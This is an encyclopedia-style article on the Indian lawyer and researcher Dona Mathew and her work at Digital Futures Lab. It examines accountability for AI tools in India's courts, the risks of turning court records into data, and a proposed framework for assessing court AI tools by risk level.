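# Dona Mathew: career and research on AI at Digital Futures Lab

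## Education, earlier work and role at Digital Futures Lab

Dona Mathew is an Indian lawyer and a researcher at Digital Futures Lab (DFL), a research and advisory firm in Goa, India, that studies how technology affects society. She researches artificial intelligence (AI) in India's courts, which have begun to use it, and in climate action in Asia, where its uses include weather forecasting, farming and disaster response. Her main publications date from 2023 onwards, and she co-wrote most of them, usually with DFL's founder, Urvashi Aneja.

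### Legal training and earlier posts

Mathew holds a B.A. LL.B., a combined arts and law degree, and an LL.M., a master's degree in law. Digital Futures Lab's staff page lists both as Indian degrees but doesn't name the universities. The Goethe-Institut, a German cultural institute, describes her background as public and criminal law in *Interview with Dona Mathew*, from about late 2024.

She held two of her earlier posts at National Law University Delhi, a public law school. Its Centre for Criminology and Victimology works on crime, punishment and the position of victims. The titles in the centre's *Publications* include work on restorative justice in cases of child sexual abuse (justice that aims to repair the harm as well as punish), wrongful incarceration, unpaid fines and the duties of frontline professionals towards victims. With the Indian Society of Criminology, the centre also publishes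 the twice-yearly *Indian Journal of Criminology* (2025), which particularly encourages empirical papers on how criminal justice is run. It is unclear from Mathew's biographies which of these subjects she worked on.

The university's Theodore Eisenberg Centre for Empirical Legal Research is named after a late American law professor who helped establish the field. Empirical legal researchers study how the law works in practice by counting case outcomes, coding the contents of judgments, or interviewing judges and court staff, whereas conventional legal scholars mostly read statutes and precedents. Of her early posts, the one at the centre looks closest to her later work at DFL, where courts became one of her two subjects.

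Mathew also worked at the Centre for Policy Research, a think tank in New Delhi, and for UN Women India, the country office of the United Nations agency for gender equality. None of her biographies gives dates for these posts. At the Centre, she was part of the Accountability Initiative, which runs large surveys that track public money from budgets and plans to where it ends up, according to Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *Accountability Initiative on building capacity towards responsive government*. The group also analyses budget trends in social programmes and studies whether local officials have the means to deliver education, health, nutrition and sanitation. Mathew worked on education policy reforms there, according to Science Gallery Bengaluru's *Building Resilient Climate Futures*, the web page of a workshop she later helped to run. As a consultant for UN Women India,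 she researched and wrote policy documents on women's economic empowerment.

Three of her biographies, on DFL's staff page and from Goethe-Institut and Science Gallery Bengaluru, list qualitative research (interviews, observation and close reading of documents), quantitative research (surveys and statistics) and legislative drafting (writing the text of proposed laws) as her skills. A fourth, in the notes to an August 2025 DFL podcast episode, lists only legislative drafting and "public policy research". It is easy to see where she could have practised the research skills, but no biography links the drafting to an employer or a bill.

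All of this comes from DFL itself or from organisations that hosted or interviewed her. Some of the wording is nearly identical across pages, so the biographies probably draw on a common text. Their agreement is therefore weak confirmation, though they contain no contradictions on her education or earlier employers.

### Digital Futures Lab

DFL began work in September 2021, according to *Digital Futures Lab* (2023), an entry in Civic Tech Field Guide, an online directory of civic technology groups. Aneja, its executive director, has a doctorate from the University of Oxford. From 2017 to 2021 she ran Tandem Research, an earlier group that worked on technology and society. Digital Futures Lab's biography of her also lists several advisory roles, including seats on a UN committee on safe digital public infrastructure (shared systems such as digital identity and payments) and a committee on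 responsible AI for the Telangana state government. She regularly advises governments and industry. DFL therefore studies the kinds of institution its director advises, which gives it access that an outside critic would lack but also some reason to be tactful.

Digital Futures Lab says on its home page that its purpose is to find paths to "equitable, safe, and just digital futures". The firm pursues this through evidence-based research, public engagement and what it calls participatory foresight. Foresight is a structured method for working out several possible futures from present trends and signals, and the participatory kind includes people from outside the research team. Mathew and her colleague Sasha John ran such an exercise at Science Gallery Bengaluru, a public gallery for science and the arts. Participants learned to spot trends and signals that hint at future climate scenarios,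 then used them to imagine and design their own climate futures. Such an exercise can bring out what people hope for or fear, but it does not forecast what will happen.

The directory entry describes DFL's geographical focus as the "global south", a label for the poorer and formerly colonised countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. On its home page, DFL now prefers "majority world", which covers roughly the same countries and emphasises that most of humanity lives in them. Some DFL pages still use the older term, and the choice of term doesn't affect what its researchers study.

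In the spring of 2023 DFL was also setting up a working group on generative AI, which produces new text, images or sound from patterns in its training data. Aneja and John organised it with Maya Indira Ganesh of the University of Cambridge. Mathew was not among the organisers, but in about early 2025 she commented on generative AI in her own subject, telling Medianama, an Indian technology news site, that its use in Indian legal work was inevitable given the workload and the pressure to bring in revenue. She also warned against taking human oversight lightly.

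Outside bodies commissioned much of what Mathew has worked on. The Rockefeller Foundation, an American philanthropy, commissioned DFL's climate project of 2023. Earth Venture Foundation, a non-profit that gives grants for scientific work on climate change, commissioned the media series that followed. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) commissioned and supported the courts report of 2026. The directory entry adds several more partners:

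- Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder;
- GIZ, the German government's development agency;
- CGAP, a partnership for financial inclusion housed at the World Bank;
- the Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation.

The entry does not separate partners that gave money from partners that helped in other ways.

Digital Futures Lab (DFL) states on both climate projects that the opinions are its own, but it had close relations with their main funder, the Rockefeller Foundation. DFL's project page lists an opinion piece that Aneja wrote with Deepali Khanna, a Rockefeller executive, which the foundation published on its website as *Bold, Urgent Proposals for Using AI in Climate Action*. Aneja and Khanna answer "maybe" to the question of whether AI has a role in fighting climate change, and they call its environmental costs hefty, so the piece gives no sign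 that the foundation was buying enthusiasm. Commissions do, however, determine which questions a small firm has the money to study.

### Work and colleagues since 2022

The earliest dated record of Mathew at DFL is the lab's newsletter *Algorithms, Justice and Accountable AI*, from about the end of May 2023. It announced a report by Aneja and Mathew on automation and AI in India's judicial system, on which the two had "spent the past year". This suggests she joined around the middle of 2022, when DFL was less than a year old. DFL gives no starting date for her, and "the past year" is a loose phrase, so she may have joined some months earlier or later.

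The first mention of climate in her record is a podcast on data and climate justice, which she recommended in the same issue's list of staff reading and listening tips. DFL had just held the first workshop of its expert network on AI and climate action in Asia. Later in 2023, Mathew was on the research team for DFL's *Counting Climate 2035*, a foresight brief on who might collect and control climate data in Asia, with Aneja, Swati Joshi and Dennis Theo. The credits do not list individual contributions, so none of the brief's arguments can be attributed to Mathew in particular. The brief was part of the Rockefeller project, AI + Climate Futures in Asia, which covered nine countries. Aneja and Mathew also wrote an opinion piece for the project, "A Dash of Optimism and a Dollop of Caution".

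Her biographies changed as her work did. The DFL staff page says her interests "lie at the intersection of law, gender and technology". The page is undated but mentions none of her DFL projects, which suggests that it was written early in her time there. By late 2024 Goethe-Institut listed her two areas as climate and legal institutions, as does Science Gallery Bengaluru. These later biographies mention gender only through the UN Women post. DFL does have a project on gender bias in large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but it appears in John's biography, not Mathew's. Her present work on legal institutions has an obvious link to her years at National Law University Delhi, but her climate work has no such link to the posts she held before DFL. None of the biographies explain why she moved into AI policy or why climate replaced gender.

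In 2024 the climate research led to a media series, Code Green. In the launch announcement, *Coming This Week*, Digital Futures Lab described the series as a way to build on the nine-country project by bringing together people from different disciplines and "voices from the ground". Mathew has led the research and coordinated the work since 2024, according to her biography in *Code Green*, Digital Futures Lab's episode listing for the podcast. The series has eleven podcast episodes, released between 5 September 2024 and 28 August 2025, and twelve newsletter issues. Digital Futures Lab's *Code Green* website credits Aneja as lead and Mathew, Meredith Stinger and Tammanna Aurora with research and curation.

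Of those two colleagues, Stinger is a qualitative researcher who has worked as a consultant with the design studio Quicksand. As a Fulbright-Nehru fellow in 2023, she spent ten months in India doing ethnographic fieldwork on the social and political effects of Aadhaar, the national digital identity system. Aurora is a lawyer, like Mathew, and also a curator. She studies the part stories and lived experience can play in legal and scientific decisions, and she handled the art direction for Code Green. John is DFL's Public Engagement Manager. She shares the firm's research with people inside and outside policy circles through reports, events and workshops, and coordinates a DFL programme that helps social-sector organisations use AI responsibly.

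In the last Code Green episode, from August 2025, Mathew, Stinger and Aurora look back on the series with Aneja. They discuss how the project began and what they learned from making it. They would like to take up critical minerals and AI in India next, as well as AI in nature conservation. In its summary, DFL attributes these interests to the team as a whole, so they may not reflect Mathew's own plans.

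In early 2025, Mathew moderated a panel on GeoAI, which is AI applied to data tied to places, such as satellite images and maps, at RightsCon, an international conference on human rights and technology held in Taipei. That year she was also the sole author of *Technology-enabled Justice in Indian Courts* (Mathew, 2025), an article that examined what happens when courts turn their proceedings into data. This article and the Goethe-Institut interview are the best places to distinguish her views from Aneja's or DFL's house position, because in both she speaks for herself.

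By January 2026 she was presenting a second study of the courts. UNDP held a roundtable on it in Bengaluru on 13 January with judges, officials, lawyers and legal technologists, and quotes her among the speakers (UNDP, *Ahead of India AI Impact Summit, experts discuss safeguards for AI*, 2026). The study, *AI for Justice* (Verghese, Mutt and colleagues, 2026), proposed a framework for how Indian courts should adopt AI. It came out on 5 February (UNDP, *AI For Justice*, 2026). The contributing authors are Leah Verghese, Smita Mutt and Lakshmi Menon for DAKSH, a Bengaluru research group that works on judicial reform, and Mathew and Aneja for DFL. Mathew and Mutt presented the findings at the UN House in New Delhi on 24 March (DAKSH, *Report Launch*, 2026), the latest dated event that places Mathew at DFL.

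Her current title is less certain than her employer. In early 2025 DFL called her a Senior Research Associate on its home page and in *Navigating GeoAI for Climate Action* (2025), its notice of the Taipei panel. An undated team list in Code Green's *library* lists her as "Research Manager". This could reflect a promotion, since DFL has had a Senior Research Manager, Aarushi Gupta, and a Research Manager would naturally rank one step below. But most of the other entries in that list are roles on the project, such as "Research Curator, Writing" for Stinger, and Mathew's may be one too. UNDP's "Researcher", from January 2026, reads like a general description. DFL is not strict about titles, since its home page lists John as a Research Associate while John's biography calls her Public Engagement Manager. Senior Research Associate is the last title that DFL clearly gave Mathew as a staff position.

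## Accountability and data in India's courts

### The eCourts project and the first AI tools

India's courts began to digitise long before they used AI. Basu and Jha (2024), in *Evaluating ICT Adoption in the Indian Judiciary*, trace the process to 1 August 2005, when the Supreme Court launched the eCourts project to make the courts cheaper, easier to reach and more transparent. The first phase started in 2007. Digital filings have gradually replaced paper ones in the third phase, which started in 2023, according to the Indian government's Press Information Bureau. The government has set aside ₹7,210 crore for this phase (roughly $880 million at 2023 exchange rates) and had released about 38% of it by April 2026, according to figures in IMPRI's *National Judicial Data Grid (NJDG)* (2026). The grid is a national database of filed, pending and decided cases that the courts keep up to date.

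Datafication means turning an activity, here a court case, into data that people can store, count and analyse. A hearing that once left a paper file now leaves dates, digital orders and sometimes a full transcript. By late 2025, AI was transcribing the Supreme Court's Constitution Bench hearings live, and software was recording witnesses' testimony in trial courts, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025).

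The Supreme Court's best-known AI tools are older. SUVAS (Supreme Court Vidhik Anuvaad Software) translates legal documents between English and Indian languages. SUPACE (Supreme Court Portal for Assistance in Court's Efficiency) helps judges by extracting and summarising information from long case files. In Bar and Bench's *AI-powered Indian judiciary*, Manthan Trivedi, whose Delhi start-up Mancorp Innovation Labs built SUPACE, compares it to YouTube's suggestions because it learns which summaries a judge finds useful and fits later ones to that pattern. S. A. Bobde, a former Chief Justice who was then patron-in-chief of the court's AI committee, called objections to SUPACE "totally unwarranted", because judges would still write their verdicts with their own intelligence and sense of right and wrong. The design gives some reason to doubt that the software's work would stay so separate from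 the judge's. If a judge tends to prefer the police's version of events and the software learns from that judge, its summaries could start to favour that version too.

### The 2023 report

DFL released *Smart Automation and Artificial Intelligence in India's Judicial System: A Case of Organised Irresponsibility?* on 1 May 2023. The report is 83 pages long, according to The Signal's *The judge and the bot* (2023). According to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #15* (2024), Aneja and Mathew mapped the emerging uses of AI in the courts, the actors and narratives behind them, and the difficulties of adoption. They also drew on earlier empirical studies of Indian courts and on cases abroad where automation had gone wrong. This kind of mapping can establish who is building which tools and on what terms, but not how often the tools make mistakes. The findings the press took from the report are not error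 rates.

For the launch, DFL held a panel with Jhalak Kakkar of National Law University Delhi, the lawyer N. S. Napinnai, Prateek Sibal of UNESCO, Sudhir Krishnaswamy of the National Law School in Bengaluru and the independent law researcher Usha Ramanathan, according to Digital Futures Lab's *Issue #10*. The report's timing helped it get press coverage. In March 2023 Justice Anoop Chitkara of the Punjab and Haryana High Court had asked ChatGPT about the law on bail in cases of cruel assault and put its answer in his order, though he said he did not rely on it to decide. The Signal, Bar and Bench and Context (in *Are AI chatbots in courts putting justice at risk?*) all mentioned the report in stories that began with this order. Later in 2023 the Delhi High Court, by contrast, rejected a ChatGPT answer that a party had relied on in a trademark case, according to Oxford's Blavatnik School of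 Government. Aneja and Mathew were at least as concerned with the tools that courts commission as with chatbots.

### Organised irresponsibility

The phrase in the report's title comes from the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, known for his work on how modern societies produce and manage risk. He developed it in the 1980s to discuss environmental dangers. Maria Grazia Galantino describes the concept as a feature of decision-making in which nobody can any longer identify who caused the harm and bears the guilt for it. For example, if ten factories discharge waste into a river, each within its permit, and the fish die, every factory can point to its permit and to the other nine, and the regulator can point to its own rules.

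In an ordinary negligence case, the injured person identifies someone who breached a duty of care and so caused the damage. Under organised irresponsibility, the harm comes from people's combined conduct, and each of them may have met their own duties or had none in writing. Harsher penalties for carelessness would therefore do little, and someone has to assign the duties before the harm occurs.

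Applied to the courts, the argument has roughly these steps:

1. Many actors build and buy court AI piecemeal, each for its own purpose.
2. Neither a legislature nor a public process has settled beforehand what the tools may do, who must test them and who answers for errors.
3. Even tools that only assist can change how judges decide.
4. So when a tool contributes to a wrong outcome, the litigant cannot trace the harm to anyone who has to answer for it.

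Good evidence supports the claim that the work is piecemeal. IMPRI notes that individual High Courts implement the eCourts project. The Signal lists three separate translation tools, one from the Supreme Court and two from non-profits, with no shared benchmark for Indian legal languages. The Supreme Court also can't impose its processes on lower courts, so record formats vary from state to state.

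Before SUPACE, Mancorp built a chatbot for the Jharkhand High Court, and Aneja and Mathew found that this deal was approved only after the fact. By the time The Signal called Trivedi, the company had run out of money and left the field. He said that it had handed its products to the Jharkhand and Patna High Courts in 2018 and to the Supreme Court in 2021, with no annual maintenance contracts, and that it was now up to the courts to disclose the code or hire auditors. Shubhashis Banerjee, a computer scientist, told The Signal that without auditors or regulators, the designer should develop the risk assessment. The Supreme Court's e-Committee, which oversees the eCourts project, does not release the minutes of its meetings, and two legal experts who requested the final Phase III proposal under the right-to-information law were refused.

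This is strong evidence that responsibility is unclear, but not that anyone was harmed. None of the press accounts identifies a litigant who lost a case because of SUPACE or SUVAS. Aneja and Mathew's theory implies that such people would be hard to find, which makes it both worrying and difficult to test.

Aneja and Mathew argue that a tool which summarises a case or extracts information can shift a judge's decision even if, as officials often say, AI will not replace human decisions. This is particularly likely if judges develop automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output more than it deserves. Ameen Jauhar of the Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy, a think tank, made a similar point to The Signal, saying that adjudication includes research and reading, so a tool used for those tasks indirectly influences the judge. If a summary leaves out a medical report, the judge may never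 learn that the report exists.

Aneja and Mathew add that writing rules and procedures into code makes them more permanent, which could cause the law to stagnate and reduce the courts' legitimacy. Indian law develops partly because judges can decide that an old rule does not fit unusual facts. A program keeps applying the old rule until someone rewrites it, and a model trained on past judgments would, in the report's words, "solidify bad precedents".

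The courts' existing software lends some support to this worry about code. Someone whom Vidushi Marda interviewed for the AI Now Institute, an American research group, describes the courts' systems as monolithic and hard to improve piece by piece. But the same interviewee gives an example that suggests paper procedure can be hard to change too. Indian law recognises electronic signatures, yet a litigant may have to print out an e-signed document and sign it again by hand, because a notary cannot attest to the digital signature. The worry seems most justified for software that applies a rule by itself, such as a filing system that rejects defective petitions, and less justified for a translation tool.

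### Does the backlog change the argument?

Delay also harms litigants, and tens of millions of cases are pending. Basu and Jha cite a 2015–16 survey of about 9,000 people, in which roughly 90% felt that their cases were delayed. Respondents lost an average of 1,039 rupees a day in costs and another 1,746 rupees in business, and 44% of litigants did not intend to go to a higher court for financial reasons. Caution about new tools can prolong these delays, which harm poor litigants proportionately more.

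According to Bar and Bench, Aneja and Mathew dispute the usual explanation for the backlog in India's courts, which officials tend to describe as a "docket explosion" in which demand for justice outruns supply. The empirical studies cited in the report instead attribute the problem to delay within cases, caused by the culture of the courts, powerful parties who benefit from delay, slow police and other agencies, and litigants without the means to attend. Faster transcription would not stop parties from deliberately prolonging cases. The number of pending cases can also mislead, because lower courts put related cases on hold while the Supreme Court settles a constitutional question.

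This goes a bit too far, because capacity clearly matters too, at least in the Supreme Court. Basu and Jha report that courts have received more cases than they disposed of in every year since 2015. Delay within cases could explain part of that shortfall. But Basu and Jha also cite a study by Rahul Hemrajani and Himanshu Agarwal, which found that Supreme Court judges already spent about 88% of their time on hearings, judgments and disposals. Even if the judges did nothing else, they would need around two decades to clear the 2017 backlog. It is less clear how much AI would add. Vikas Mahendra expects the district courts to reach "four to five times" their present efficiency, but he helped to build the Supreme Court's transcription tool and is describing his own product.

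Aneja returned to the question in *Indian courts are using AI without accountability* (2026), an opinion piece in ThePrint with Angela Lusigi of UNDP and Surya Prakash B S of DAKSH. They agree that the present situation is unacceptable, but call the claim that AI will fix it without harms of its own unproven. That seems right. The backlog is a reason to try AI tools, but a litigant hurt by a bad summary still needs someone to complain to.

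A simpler solution would be to hold the user responsible. Another opinion piece in ThePrint recommends Singapore's 2024 guidelines, under which the court stays neutral on whether people use generative AI and disciplines lawyers who can't account for what they file. This works well for a lawyer using a chatbot but less well for SUPACE, where the user is a judge and the litigant may never see the summary. Appeals offer some protection. In July 2026 the Supreme Court set aside orders of two company law tribunals that had relied on precedents invented by AI. But a slanted summary is harder to detect than an invented precedent, because it leaves no false citation in the order for anyone to look up.

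The claim that nobody has set rules is also weaker than in 2023. The Supreme Court's *Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts, 2026*, open for comment until 20 June, include principles of accountability and auditability. According to the Alternative Law Forum, a legal group in Bengaluru, they would create an apex body and AI committees, and list permitted and prohibited uses. *Commitments Without Architecture* (2026), in the NUALS Law Journal, criticizes gaps in the draft. Because the courts drafted the regulations for themselves, they would not supply the legislative process that Aneja and Mathew found missing.

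### Mathew's article on court data

In her 2025 article in the *Journal of Development Policy and Practice*, Mathew moves from the tools to the data they need. She writes in the abstract that technology has increased the collection of data from court proceedings, in formats that suit AI developers. She notes that the risks of incomplete or biased datasets are well known, so she focuses on system-level harms, which could arise even if every record were accurate.

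One concern is over-reliance on the parts of justice that people can count. A court can easily count how many cases a judge closes in a month, but not whether the losing side felt heard. If promotions depended on that count, judges would have a reason to take the easy cases first. Mathew also warns that datafication can hinder the development of legal theory. She does not explain how in the abstract, though the 2023 argument about rules in code suggests one way. She is also concerned about the commercialisation of case data, in which companies profit from records that courts made public for other reasons. She presents all three as possibilities and does not estimate in the abstract how likely or how large they are.

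She concludes from this that "open-by-default" models, under which courts publish case data unless there is a reason to withhold it, need "a careful rethink". She asks for safeguards based in law and developed through wide deliberation, not for the records to be closed. She and Aneja had asked for something similar in 2023.

The open-court principle is long established in India. The *Draft Handbook on Judicial Information Management* (2023), a draft policy on court records, points out that Article 145(4) of the Constitution requires the Supreme Court to deliver its judgments in open court. In practice, openness used to be limited because a stranger had to go to the courthouse and ask for a particular file. DAKSH's *Regulatory Framework for Data Protection and Open Courts* (2021) argues for new ways to restore the controls that paper records once provided.

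Suppose the police accuse a man of assault and he applies for bail. The judge's order gives his name, the accusation and the police's account of his past, and the court publishes it online. A company's program downloads the order along with millions of others and extracts the names, charges, judges and outcomes into a table. The company sells lawyers statistics on how often each judge grants bail, and sells landlords a search by name. A year later a court acquits the man. The acquittal is a separate document, and if the company hasn't matched it to the bail order, a landlord who searches for the man's name may see only the accusation.

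The case is invented, but parts of it resemble real events. Aneja and Mathew noted in 2023 that people had used software that extracts names to identify and profile women who had filed domestic abuse cases under section 498A of the Indian Penal Code. They also cited a 2020 news report from the United States on automated background checks that wrongly labelled prospective tenants as criminals. In the invented case, it would be hard to hold anyone responsible for the bail order, because the judge gave reasons, the court published them, and the company collected public documents.

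The best argument against restricting such data is that the public needs it to hold judges accountable. The Vidhi Centre for Legal Policy's *Open Courts in the Digital Age* recommends an open data policy for the whole judiciary. In *The Promise of Machine Learning for the Courts of India*, Bhupatiraju, Chen and Joshi (2020) argue that analysis of court data can reveal discrimination that people in the courtroom do not notice. Ramos-Maqueda and Chen (2024) add that judicial data around the world has gone largely unused, so much of this benefit may still be to come.

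Some of the conflict disappears because courts can be open about how they work without exposing litigants. Aneja and Mathew's 2023 criticism was of institutional secrecy, and publishing a contract or an algorithm need not expose any litigant. In Poland, judges suspected that software was allocating cases unevenly, and a court ruled in 2021 that the details of the algorithm had to be public. In the bail example, the lawyers' product would work just as well without the accused man's name, but the landlords' search would be useless without it. Courts could therefore remove names from bulk downloads and lose little of the information about how often each judge grants bail.

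But withholding the names that identify litigants could also hide bias. A researcher who wants to know whether a judge treats Hindu and Muslim applicants alike may have to infer religion from those names. The *Draft Handbook on Judicial Information Management* points to a compromise, with a matrix of who may see which records and a separate application for bulk access. Researchers could then get the names on conditions that a data broker would not meet. However, the courts would be deciding who may investigate them, so a researcher they turn down would need a way to appeal to someone else.

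## How courts should assess AI tools

In 2023 Aneja and Mathew examined who is accountable when a court's AI tool goes wrong, and found that often nobody clearly was. *AI for Justice* (2026), a DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab report they wrote with three DAKSH researchers, proposes a way for courts to settle this before they start using a tool. The report lists its five authors by organisation and does not say who wrote which chapter, so none of its arguments can be credited to Mathew alone.

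### Methods and findings

The authors had six months for the study. They read other countries' guidance on AI in courts, frameworks for assessing risk and guidelines for public purchasing. They also held semi-structured interviews with sitting and retired judges, court staff, technology companies, civil society groups and academics. They visited courts that use some of the tools and sent out a draft for comment. They don't state how many people they interviewed. Of the nine who agreed to be named, two come from companies that build AI for courts. These methods are suited to studying how courts come to adopt AI, which courts rarely document, but they can't establish how common each practice is.

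The authors found that adoption is ad hoc and poorly documented. Companies approach judges and registrars directly, give demonstrations and then often run free trials. These trials are risky because a court that has come to rely on a tool will find it hard to refuse when the supplier starts charging. Courts call almost anything short of full deployment a "pilot", and some pilots go on for months without an agreed end date. Adalat AI, a non-profit whose software transcribes and translates speech, was working in courts in nine states by 8 December 2025 under agreements with individual High Courts.

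Adoption also depends on individual supporters. A whole project may depend on one judge who likes the tool, and the purchase can stall when that judge moves to another court. The registrars who run court administration are district judges on temporary postings, so they move too. One interviewee described a judicial officer who simply bought an AI tool from the computer equipment budget.

Indian courts are under pressure to adopt AI tools largely because of their backlog. Nearly 55 million cases were pending in the country's district and High Courts on 15 December 2025. According to the German broadcaster DW, a 2018 government paper estimated that clearing the backlog would take 324 years at the pace of that time.

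Some of the people under this pressure turn to shadow AI, the use of AI tools at work without the institution's knowledge or approval. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab say it is rising in courts, but their evidence is thin. They cite a blog post by the research firm Forrester about governments in general, and an interview for the claim that Indian court staff already use free tools. Their main figure comes from UNESCO's 2024 global survey, in which 44% of judicial operators (judges and others who work in the justice system) had used AI tools for work. *Response Paper to the Supreme Court of India’s Draft Regulations* (Mrudula V and Harikrishnan R, Alternative Law Forum, 2026) reports that only 9% had received any training or information about AI, and that 73% wanted mandatory rules. None of these percentages is specific to India. ThePrint's *UNDP-commissioned report flags ‘shadow use’ of AI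 in India’s legal sector* (2026) appeared with an editor's query still in the text about whether the 44% referred to India or the world.

The most visible danger of such tools is hallucination, when a generative model presents false content as fact. In 2025 a civil judge in Bengaluru cited two Supreme Court judgments that did not exist, and a lawyer in the appeal suggested that AI was the cause. In another case, *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao*, the Supreme Court found that a trial court had relied on four non-existent judgments, according to The Free Press Journal.

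### Why high and low risk are not enough

Many rules on AI sort tools into high risk and low risk, and attach nearly all the safeguards to the high-risk group. The authors think this is a mistake for courts, partly because the label affects how people behave. A clerk who has heard that a tool is low risk will probably check its output less carefully, and the missed errors can add up.

Assessors also tend to look for immediate harm and miss harm that builds up over years. Suppose a court uses software to decide which cases to hear each day, and the software tends to push older cases down the list. Waiting another month hardly violates a litigant's rights. But if this happens every month, and mostly to the same kinds of litigant, the court is no longer treating people equally.

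The authors therefore start from the rights a tool could affect, such as a fair trial, liberty, privacy and equality. They ask how the task, type of case and type of litigant combine to threaten those rights. The same software may translate a commercial contract and a rape survivor's statement, but an error or leak in the second case could do irreversible harm. The court then considers its safeguards and places the proposed use on one of four levels.

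| Risk level | What it means | What the court does next |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Little or no risk | May go ahead with basic safeguards |
| Medium | Violations of rights are more likely, but good practice can limit them | Demands non-negotiable assurances from the supplier |
| High | Harm is likelier still and needs stricter measures | Runs the full technical assessment and goes ahead only with a score of at least 60% |
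| High, with prohibition | Harm is certain whatever the safeguards | Does not use AI |

This is an improvement, but the authors' own objection still partly applies. One level is still called "low" and gets the lightest checks, and a clerk may still be less careful on hearing the word. It helps that each label covers only a particular use in a particular kind of case, so a court can't approve a translation tool once and then use it for everything. Courts also have to keep monitoring tools at every level.

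### The four assessments, applied to witness testimony

In October 2025 the Kerala High Court directed all courts in the state to record witness testimony with Adalat AI. Stenographers had done this by hand, which is slow and produces errors of its own. The hypothetical example below applies the authors' questions to this kind of tool. It does not describe what Kerala did.

**Institutional readiness.** The court first checks whether it has rules on AI, trained staff, adequate equipment, a clearly defined problem and a way to measure success. Kerala would do well on some of these. Its High Court has its own IT directorate and a policy for the lower courts, which bars generative AI from drafting judgments and bans outside platforms that require users to upload confidential material, according to Global Voices. The court would still have to check the microphones in each courtroom and record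 how long testimony takes now and how many mistakes stenographers make. Without those figures, it couldn't show that the software had helped. It should also ask whether hiring more stenographers would solve the problem. To move on, it must answer yes to every essential question and score at least 60% overall.

**Risk.** Next the court looks at the task. Speech software can mishear accents and dialects that were rare in its training data, and it can fill a pause with words nobody spoke. If a witness says "I did not see the knife" and the software drops the "not", the sentence still reads normally. The authors also worry about witnesses who hesitate because they are not fluent or confident in court, since a model that handles pauses badly would distort their evidence most. A court might reasonably rate the tool medium risk in a dispute over a boundary wall and high risk when a child testifies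 about sexual abuse.

In the technical assessment, the supplier has to disclose its funders, explain where the tool's training data came from, document its tests for bias, keep a record of all outputs and accept third-party audits. Because Adalat AI is a non-profit that depends on grants, it would also have to show that its funding will last. For a medium- or high-risk use, the supplier must agree to test the tool in a sandbox, a closed environment where mistakes don't affect anyone's case.

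The court and supplier also need to agree on how much error is acceptable. The paper gives an error rate below 1% as an example for transcription, but an average can hide a much higher rate for some speakers. Suppose nine witnesses in ten speak a dialect in which the software gets 0.5% of words wrong, the tenth speaks one in which it gets 5% wrong, and all of them say the same number of words. The average is 0.95%, so the tool passes, although the tenth witness's transcript has ten times as many errors as each of the others. The court should therefore ask for separate results for each dialect.

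**Ongoing assessment.** Once the tool is running, the court checks it periodically with information from the supplier. It could compare a sample of transcripts with the audio every month, and see whether corrections are more frequent in some districts or after a software update. It needs an error log, a complaints process and a way to stop the tool quickly. One pilot court in Delhi has a sensible routine for individual transcripts. The court tells litigants and lawyers that software is transcribing, the stenographer checks the text, and the witness and judge both sign it before it goes into the case file.

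The weakest part of the scheme is probably the scoring. The report gives no reason for the 60% threshold, and a total score lets a supplier make up for poor bias testing with good paperwork. The essential questions prevent this in the readiness assessment, but the instructions for the technical assessment mention only the total, so a court would be wise to add essential questions of its own. The authors have tested the framework only internally and expect it to need refinement across different levels of court and different regions.

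### Could overstretched courts do this?

Judging by the authors' evidence, most courts could not currently make such assessments. They describe courts that rely on a few staff with minimal technical qualifications, and committees of judges who may lack the expertise to identify a tool's risks. They recommend that each High Court create a permanent technical cadre under a chief information or technology officer, with data scientists, security specialists and AI ethics officers, plus dedicated staff in the district courts. They cite the Kerala, Patna, Allahabad, Uttarakhand and Manipur High Courts as examples to follow.

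The authors note concerns that permanent staff might not keep up with the technology and have uncertain career prospects in the courts. They would also allow contract and outsourced staff, because High Courts differ in capacity. They do not estimate what any of this would cost. The third phase of the eCourts project sets aside ₹53.57 crore for AI, blockchain and other future technology, about 0.7% of that phase's budget.

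A court without such staff should fail the readiness assessment, and the authors would want it to fix its shortcomings before going further. That is reasonable for official tools, but it doesn't reduce the backlog, and clerks can still open a free chatbot on their phones. In a list of dos and don'ts, the authors advise these clerks to test a tool with dummy data first, avoid free versions, keep parties' names and health records out of it, and never use it to analyse a pending case. They also advise clerks to disclose each use, which may be asking a lot of a clerk whose court has not approved the tool.

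### Does human review catch the errors?

*AI for Justice* says a person with legal knowledge should approve every AI output before a court uses it. This is consistent with Mathew's earlier remark to Medianama that human oversight should not be taken lightly, as Digital Futures Lab paraphrases it.

The record so far is discouraging. In the *Gummadi* case, the trial judge was effectively the human reviewer and let through four nonexistent judgments. In the company law case of July 2026, a tribunal and then its appellate tribunal relied on invented precedents, and the error stood until the Supreme Court overturned their rulings. The court then directed the Bar Council to draw up guidelines, according to the OECD's *Indian Supreme Court Overturns Rulings Based on Fake AI-Generated Legal Precedents* (2026). Reviewers missed these invented citations even though such errors are among the easier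 ones to catch. But cases in which a judge or clerk deleted a false citation don't reach the news, so nobody knows what share of errors reviewers miss.

Apar Gupta of the Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, blames automation bias and told NDTV that people tend to treat wordy output as authoritative. DAKSH and Digital Futures Lab accept that this is a problem, and cite software in the United Kingdom that miscalculated the wealth of divorcing spouses for many months before anyone noticed. They therefore ask courts to look at errors in aggregate as well as reviewing individual outputs, since a reviewer who sees one transcript at a time is unlikely to notice that the software keeps failing on the same dialect.

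Careful review also uses up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. According to DW, Chief Justice Surya Kant has said from the bench that AI is adding work because court staff must now check whether citations exist. Properly checking transcribed witness testimony means listening to the recording again or having a stenographer follow the text as it appears. A court that does not count this work will overestimate how much time the tool saves.

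### Reception and the Supreme Court's draft rules

The report had a friendly reception. At the launch, D. K. Upadhyay, Chief Justice of the Delhi High Court, said that AI was here to stay and that courts needed a robust framework to govern it, ThePrint reported. But the panel was not very independent, because it included Angela Lusigi of UNDP, which had commissioned the report, and Rajiv Shakdher, a retired chief justice who had sat on the report's advisory panel. Neither ThePrint's story nor the later opinion piece by Aneja, Lusigi and Surya Prakash names a court that has used the assessments.

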